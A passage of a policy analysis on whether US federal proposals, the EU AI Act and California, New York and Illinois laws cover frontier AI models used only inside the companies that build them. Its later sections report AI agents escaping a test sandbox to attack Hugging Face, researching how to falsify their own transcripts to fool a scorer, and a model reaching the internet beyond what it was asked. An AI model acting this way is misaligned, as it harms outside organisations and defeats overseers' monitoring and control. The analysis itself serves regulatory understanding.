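The access period is also counted back from a planned release, so it can easily start after internal use does. If the framework had existed when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, a 30-day period ending that day would have begun on March 8, twelve days after staff started using the model. According to TechTarget, an earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, which would have moved the start back to early January, before widespread internal use. If a developer never plans to release a model, there is no date to count back from.

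The administration finished the framework in early August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had still not published the text in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Some details have emerged from a White House meeting with AI companies on August 4. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review would leave out open models, whose weights anyone can download. The threshold for a covered model is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether a developer has withheld one from review.

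It is also unclear how voluntary the system is. 高 reports that in late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, and officials approved access one partner at a time. The article cites Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thinks companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House regards a model as a national security risk. Five Democratic senators complained about such improvised control in an August letter. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes the standards for judging a model's risk as opaque. Informal pressure may work well on a company that wants to launch a product, because the government can delay the launch, but it has much less force against internal use that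 officials do not know about.

Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has also proposed making early access compulsory. His Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to register frontier models and give the NSA their weights at least 21 days before introducing them into interstate or foreign commerce, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Developers that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model "remains available". Judging by this summary, the bill has the weakness that Kwon and Casper saw in S.2938, because a company that never put its model on the market might never miss the deadline or face the daily fine.

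Congress has not required review before release. On September 29, 2026, Senator Warner sought the Senate's unanimous consent for an AI safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. A single objection defeats such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill was one of two on AI safety that Republican senators kept from a fast vote that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On the day Cruz objected, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on audits and internal controls.

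Other efforts were also stuck. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. By the end of September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was uncertain whether senators could introduce a bill before the November elections, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

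In October, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued that safeguards must also cover risky, non-public uses of advanced models (*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*). But the Senate negotiators' draft of a federal law would override state AI laws, and California and New York already have rules that explicitly address internal use. Unless Congress wrote similar duties into the federal law, developers could have fewer obligations for their internal models than they do now.

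## Does the EU AI Act cover models used only in-house?

The EU AI Act probably covers some of the models that developers use only in-house, but its wording is unclear and the Court of Justice of the European Union has not ruled on the question. The uncertainty arises because the Act can apply to an AI system as soon as its developer starts using it, but applies to a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind Claude or ChatGPT, only once the developer places it on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether in-house use can ever count as placing a model on the market.

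Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026) makes the most detailed case that the Act can cover models used only in-house. Pistillo favours a broad reading but calls the question open. Apollo Research published an earlier version of his argument, summarised in its *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). He also co-wrote Apollo's 2025 primer on internal deployment.

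### Systems and models

The Act dates from 2024, and the EU first amended it in July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm summary, describes a delay to the rules for high-risk systems as the most consequential change. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the provisions that determine whether the Act covers internal use did not change.

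A system is a model plus the software that lets people or other programs use it, so ChatGPT is a system with a GPT model inside it. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, the same provision mentions only placing on the market. Three definitions in Article 3 explain these terms:

- Placing on the market (Article 3(9)) means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time.
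- Making available on the market (Article 3(10)) means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.
- Putting into service (Article 3(11)) means supplying a system for first use, either to the organisation that will use it or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose".

Only the definition of putting into service mentions a developer's own use, and it applies only to systems.

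This matters because the duties that suit a frontier developer apply to models rather than systems. The strictest rules for systems cover high-risk uses such as recruitment, but not writing software. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in most American proposals. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk.

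Suppose an American developer trains a research model with 3 × 10^25 operations and never plans to release it. The developer builds the model into a coding agent, which writes training code for the model's successor. Most of the engineers who use the agent work in San Francisco, but one team is in Dublin.

### Four routes into the Act

Pistillo's simplest argument relies on the words "own use". When the Dublin team starts working with the coding agent, the developer supplies a system for its own use in the Union and so puts it into service. This holds even though the company is American, because Article 2(1)(a) applies to providers wherever they are. The Act doesn't define "supply", but Pistillo takes it to mean making available, as it does in other EU product laws. It is hard to see what "own use" could refer to if it excluded this case.

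Pistillo also considers whether giving a system to employees could count as placing it on the market. The Commission's general guide to product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. On this reading, the developer has placed the agent, and the model with it, on the market in Dublin. He doubts that this fits the natural meaning of the phrase. It would also leave little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service, and lawmakers presumably meant different things by the two terms.

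The other two routes depend on where people use the system or its output. Under Article 2(1)(b), the Act applies to deployers in the Union, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, which would include the Dublin office. Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the Union if someone uses the system's output inside it. The agent could therefore still fall within the Act if only the San Francisco engineers ran it but they sent its code output to colleagues in Dublin.

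All four routes require some connection to the EU, so a developer could avoid them by keeping its European staff away from both the agent and its output. Regulators might argue that the successor, once on sale in Europe, is itself an output of the agent. That would be a very broad reading of "output", since the Act's examples are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The successor itself would have to meet the Act's requirements for models, but only after the agent had finished its work.

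### From the system to the model

The arguments so far mostly bring the coding agent within the Act, and doing so adds few duties. To argue that the Act also covers the model inside the agent, Pistillo relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under this recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market. In the example, this happens when the Dublin team first uses the agent.

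Pistillo finds this more persuasive than the broad reading of "placing on the market". A model can do very little on its own. To automate research, it needs access to code, computing power and other tools, and connecting it to them makes it part of a system. Almost any model that a company uses seriously would therefore qualify, but a checkpoint in storage would not.

Recital 97 seems to cover only some of the four routes. It requires the provider to make the system available on the market or put it into service, and the definition of putting into service refers to own use "in the Union". If the San Francisco engineers only send code to Dublin, the agent may fall within the Act under Article 2(1)(c) without triggering the duties that apply to the model.

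A more serious weakness is that a recital can help interpret a legal rule but cannot be one itself, as the Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989). Pistillo cites the case to support using recitals for interpretation. Elsewhere he uses the same principle against developers, arguing that recital 109 cannot widen the research exemption beyond what the articles allow. A developer could likewise argue that the legislators left "putting into service" out of the rule on models, and that a recital cannot add it. Pistillo's best reply is that recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, without adding to the rule.

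He also points out that the narrow reading could have an odd result, with the Act applying to in-house systems built on narrow, weaker models but not to those built on the most capable general-purpose ones. He concedes in a footnote that lawmakers might have wanted this, since the Act's duties for general-purpose models are in some ways lighter than those for systems.

Recital 97 makes an exception for models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An assistant that answers staff questions about travel expenses would qualify. The coding agent is harder to classify. The developer could argue that the agent is useful but not essential, because its engineers can write the training code themselves. That argument would be less convincing at a company where AI already writes most of the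 code.

This debate may not matter for the largest models. Under the recital's next sentence, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly treated the absence of systemic risk as a third condition for the exception. The research model in the example, at three times the threshold, would not qualify. A developer might still argue that the "relevant" obligations are only those that apply once a model is on the market, which would leave the original dispute unresolved.

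### The research exemptions

Three exclusions in the Act protect research, and the developer of a research model would naturally rely on them.

Article 2(8) excludes the research, testing and development that a company does before it places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo replies that this only determines when the Act begins to apply. Training the research model and building the agent remain outside the Act, but it applies once the Dublin team starts work. Recital 25 supports him because it preserves the duty to comply once a company puts the resulting system into service. He leaves open which earlier steps are exempt. The exclusion is also hard to apply to a model that engineers keep retraining after their colleagues have begun to use it, because each new checkpoint is both a product of research and part of a system already in service.

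The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". That phrase more likely means a deliberate field trial than an accident like OpenAI's in July, when its agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, because the Act also defines a plan for real-world testing. The plan sets out the test's objectives, location, duration and the people involved.

The exclusion in Article 2(6) still applies after internal use begins. It covers AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". A developer could describe nearly everything its research model does as research, but Pistillo argues that "specifically" and "sole" limit the exclusion to models built for science and used for nothing else. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is no longer excluded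 once the system is in service.

The Act doesn't define either kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, known as REACH. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes developing a product or scaling up its production. He draws two tests from these definitions, the scale of the work and its purpose. Training a small model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would count as scientific research. So would OpenAI's training of deliberately simple models to make their internal calculations easier to understand. Finding better ways to use a company's processors and writing training code for a successor model that the company intends to sell would both be product-oriented. On this view, the coding agent in the example is not exempt.

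The comparison with chemicals has limits, and Pistillo acknowledges several. Size alone doesn't make research commercial, as the Large Hadron Collider shows. The EU's data protection law describes scientific research much more broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also difficult to judge in advance. A company might train a model to investigate a general question about learning, then build its next product on the answer. Article 2(6) also refers to systems "or" models, so a developer could put an ordinary general-purpose model into a system built purely for science and claim the exemption for the system.

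The last exclusion is in Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model and leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes from this and the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" that the Act's duties on documentation, testing, incidents and security all depend on a model being on the market. It argues that a research model that a company is testing and never means to release falls into a structural gap, because legislators had a finished, static model in mind, though it acknowledges that the text leaves some room for interpretation.

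Whether this exclusion covers the example depends on whether, under recital 97, the Dublin team's first use of the agent places the model on the market. If it does, the period "before" placement has ended, and so has the exclusion. If it doesn't, a model that the company never releases stays in that period permanently, though a strict reader could object that "before" assumes a later release. Recital 97 is also narrower than the article, since it excludes only models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. That would help regulators if the Dublin team also used the agent for ordinary work.

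Pistillo's summary is too confident in calling it a "clear-cut rule" that internal use triggers the Act. His case is strong for systems that staff use in the EU. It is reasonable for the models inside those systems, particularly models that pose systemic risk, but a court could reject it on a natural reading of the text. It is weak for a model that a company has only tested. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in falls between these cases, because a small number of OpenAI's staff used it for research. If any of them worked in the EU, OpenAI may have put it into service before the test began. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) connects the same incident to this debate and warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts models they never release.

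### What the Commission's guidance settles

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) include a provider's use of a model for internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market, as Pistillo notes. According to the Commission's FAQ, this applies only if the processes are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the EU.

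The Commission has therefore rejected the view that a model reaches the market only when outsiders can use it. If the coding agent also maintained the software behind a chatbot that the company sells in Europe, its model would very probably count as placed on the market. If the agent worked only on the successor, that would depend on whether work for a future product is "essential for providing" it. The FAQ doesn't cover that case, and its short description of market placement leaves out the 2024 document's separate condition about systemic risk.

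The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. A developer that disagrees would have to be willing to defend its own reading in court.

### Duties that start before release

The Act is clearer about models that the developer intends to sell in the EU. Some duties begin while the model is still private. The earliest comes from Article 52, which requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations or it becomes known that it will.

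Suppose the developer spreads the 3 × 10^25 operations evenly over 90 days. The model crosses the threshold on day 30, so the developer should notify the Commission by day 44, more than six weeks before training ends. The deadline could fall earlier, because a developer usually knows its computing budget before training begins. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. According to the FAQ, if the Commission disagrees, the extra obligations apply as soon as the model meets the threshold, which can be during training.

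Unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the US Senate, notification would inform officials that a model exists. But it is unclear whether the duty covers a model that nobody plans to release. The FAQ refers in one place to notifying the Commission "when developing" a model with systemic risk, and in another to models "to be placed on the EU market". The Act's definition of a provider also includes placing the model on the market, so the research model's status again depends on whether internal use counts as doing so.

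The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from the development, market placement or use of those models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show compliance, is more specific about timing. Pistillo quotes its requirement that signatories assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Signatories may proceed with developing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risk, so signatories would have to evaluate the coding agent's main skill.

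This is the closest EU rules come to setting a condition on private training. A signatory that found an unacceptable risk during a training run would have to reduce it before continuing. But the company itself judges whether a risk is unacceptable, and it might not have to do so for a model that never counts as being on the market.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these rules. Meta did not sign the Code, but the Act still binds it, and it has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

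The Commission learns much less about these early assessments than about a finished product. Signatories submit a detailed Model Report when they place a model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It also covers how risks and safeguards differ between the versions the company sells or uses, and outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A regulator would need this information to understand internal use, but it may arrive after weeks of such use.

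In the example, the developer must submit a Model Report when it puts the agent to work in Dublin, but only if doing so places the model on the market, which is disputed. Otherwise, it never has to submit one.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It could only engage with providers informally until August 2, 2026, although their duties had begun a year earlier, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of control and cyber offence, according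 to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Two days before the powers took effect, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties to assess risks and report incidents. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be its best source on models that companies have not declared.

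The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission did not send requests to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for providers to bring their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU. That omission is important for in-house models, because whether the Act applies to them may depend on their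 availability in the EU.

In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic models' unauthorised access to three organisations. Virkkunen said the questions addressed security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or new ones. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the questioning as the first enforcement test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases at all.

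The AI Office can question both companies without settling that dispute, because they sell other models in the EU and so are already providers. But it would have to prove that the Act covers a research prototype before it could fine a company for breaching the Act's duties on that prototype. The threat to withdraw a model also has little force against a developer that never planned to sell it. A recall might do more, because the Act's definition of recall for AI systems includes taking them out of service. However, the definition refers to a system "made available to deployers", so the Commission would have to argue that the developer's own staff in Europe count as deployers.

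## What do California, New York and Illinois require for internal use?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, and to send state officials confidential summaries of their risk assessments. None of the states requires a developer to get permission before training a model or using it internally. Only California's law is in force so far. The state office that administers it concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face.

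### California's two tracks

Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, sets two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that intends to pass the computing threshold becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, well before the model is ready to sell.

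Under section 22757.12(c), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it "deploys" a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. SB 53 defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, excluding access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company could therefore use a model internally for years, and let outside testers examine it, without having to publish a transparency report.

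The track for internal use applies only to large developers. Section 22757.12(a) requires them to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a developer's safety policy. The framework must cover ten topics, and three of them deal expressly with unreleased models or internal use:

- how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally" (paragraph 4);
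- how it prevents insiders and outsiders from tampering with unreleased weights or moving them without permission (paragraph 7);
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight (paragraph 10).

Section 22757.12(d) also requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing.

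These duties concern catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. The definition covers risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", so it applies even to weights that nobody is running. But it excludes an internal agent likely to cause only a few million dollars of damage.

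Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the timing, assuming Anthropic used more than 10^26 operations to train it. Anthropic's staff began using the model widely on February 24, 2026. By then the company had to publish and follow a framework explaining how it reviewed risks before extensive internal use. The transparency report was due by the time Anthropic gave partners the model for defensive work, a release it announced on April 7. On a three-month schedule, however, the state might not have received the summary of any internal-use assessment until May, after the public had read the system card.

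### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

SB 53 does not define "extensively" or "internal use". "Extensively" could refer to the number of employees who use a model, the amount of work the model does, or how sensitive the work is. The choice matters for cases like the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, which only a small number of OpenAI's staff used, although hundreds of agents were running at once during the test. It is also unclear whether running a model in a test counts as internal use. Paragraph 10 is broader than paragraph 4 because it omits the word "extensively", so a framework has to address catastrophic risk from light internal use too, even if the company never holds a formal review.

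The developer also decides what the framework contains. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A framework could promise a thorough review by outside experts before internal use, or a short meeting of managers. The law would hold each company to its own promises, so a cautious company that promised more would have more ways to break the law.

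The summaries have a similar weakness, because the duty covers "any assessment" but sets no minimum for what an assessment must contain. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a reporting duty without such a minimum encourages companies to assess risks less rigorously or not at all. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring large developers to describe how they assess internal-use risk and to follow that description. But a company that described only one brief assessment a year would have little to summarise.

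Revenue is a strange test for a duty about internal use, because companies earn most of their revenue from the products they release. A well-funded laboratory that trained an enormous model, sold nothing and had no large affiliate would not be required to have a framework or send summaries. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53's civil penalties would not apply if it failed to do so, because section 22757.15 imposes them only on large developers.

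Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments removed internal-use risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and replaced them with the confidential summaries. Legislators also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee wrote that these changes addressed the concerns of the bill's opponents. As a result, outsiders can read a company's general plan for internal use, but not what it found when it applied the plan to a particular model. (How useful the summaries are to the officials who receive them is a question about trade secrecy.)

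### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a rewritten version, closer to California's law, on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The Illinois House had approved the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

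The final New York text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat most of California's wording, including its computing and revenue thresholds, its ten topics for frameworks, and its undefined phrase about extensive internal use. They differ mainly in reporting and enforcement.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
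|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
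| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |

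New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours to report an incident. That period can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't postpone the report until it has finished investigating. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the period begins. All three states require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

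Of the three laws' requirements, registration comes closest to a condition on private training. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, so the duty applies even if the model is never released. But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and nothing about its models. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. A full year's penalty would be $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million.

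New York's law also applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. A model that engineers in San Francisco train and use on servers in Texas could therefore fall outside the law until the company releases it to customers in New York, even though the text expressly covers internal use. The California and Illinois laws have no equivalent general geographical limit.

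Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

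For internal use, the audit matters more than the higher fines. An auditor could compare the commitments in a company's framework with records of how it decided to use a model. Under these laws, no other outsider can demand to see those records unless there is an investigation. The audit checks compliance, though, and would not establish that a model is safe. Some provisions are also written as if models will be released. A company must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed plus 5 years", but it is unclear when that period ends for a model the company never deploys.

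New York's law is more flexible than California's. Its new office can write rules and may consider requiring additional reports, including more information after a critical safety incident. California gave its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. Every year, starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions of frontier models and their developers, but this duty doesn't cover the terms "extensively" or "critical safety incident."

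### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways, and frontier developers of any size must report one:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
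4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds of incident count only if harm has already happened. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws until somebody was hurt. Property damage would not be enough for the first or third kind. California chose this deliberately, in late amendments that limited several kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

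Only the fourth kind can give officials a warning before anyone is injured. It is also the most complicated, because a developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive, what a test was designed to elicit, and whether the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Arnold and Llerena examined this question in July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted its involvement, and concluded that the answer was arguably no. They covered all three state laws, although only California's was in force. They assumed that at least one of the models involved had passed the 10^26 threshold.

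The first three kinds of incident are easy to rule out. Nobody stole a model's weights and nobody was injured. The attack resembled one of the law's examples of catastrophic conduct, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but that did not count because nobody was injured.

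That leaves the fourth kind, and the incident must meet every part of it. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, since they got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available method to solve the task. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

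The evidence on this point became stronger in August, when METR reported that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts. The agents expected OpenAI's automatic scorer to check for cheating, though in this case it did not read transcripts. Trying to deceive that scorer looks much like trying to subvert the developer's monitoring, even if the agents mostly wanted to fool the scorer, as OpenAI could reply, and had no particular wish to deceive humans.

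The exclusion for evaluations has caused more disagreement. San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, was not designed to produce an attack on a real company.

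The narrower reading fits the text better. The exclusion appears only in the fourth part of the definition, so a developer would still have to report a death that a model caused during a test. The broader reading would also exempt much of the most dangerous behaviour, because developers often reduce safeguards on their strongest models when testing them.

In another case from the KQED article, a researcher testing an early Mythos model asked it to escape from a sealed-off system and send a message. The model did so, then took further steps to reach the wider internet. The researcher had requested the escape, so the exclusion would cover it even if it involved deception, but the further steps are harder to classify.

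Arnold and Llerena thought the last requirement, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and this incident caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. They saw only a distant connection between the incident and a future disaster that kills dozens of people.

There is also a reasonable argument that a report was due. The law requires only a demonstration that catastrophic risk has grown, not a near-catastrophe. Hundreds of agents evaded their developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, and the definition of catastrophic risk names both kinds of conduct. A regulator could have treated that as evidence that a much larger attack had become more likely. Still, a company's lawyers could reasonably have advised that no report was due.

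California officials sided with the company. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, so he could not have relied on its details. The office did not publicly change its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

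A mandatory report would have added little in this case. OpenAI connected its test to the break-in on July 20, so California's deadline would have been August 4, two weeks after the company told the public. New York's rule would have required a report by July 23. Either report would have had to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualified, a short description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. Officials would not have been entitled to details of the test environment or the earlier warnings that OpenAI missed.

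The duty would matter more when a company prefers to stay silent, as OpenAI did about its agents' edits to a German coding forum. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover that incident either, or the ones at Anthropic and Meta. The public can also submit reports to California's office, but Hugging Face would have struggled to do so because for several days it did not know whose models had attacked it.

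Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that, under the definition, a developer must establish deception and increased risk before it has to report, although reporting is meant to give officials the information they need to judge such things. They would require developers to report stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards.

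### Enforcing a company's own promises

If most incidents are not reportable, enforcement depends largely on whether developers follow their frameworks. The first public dispute over whether a developer had done so concerned a released model, but the same provision also binds developers to their promises about internal use.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model with that rating, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company denied the claim, saying the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy,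 the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, because an earlier, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

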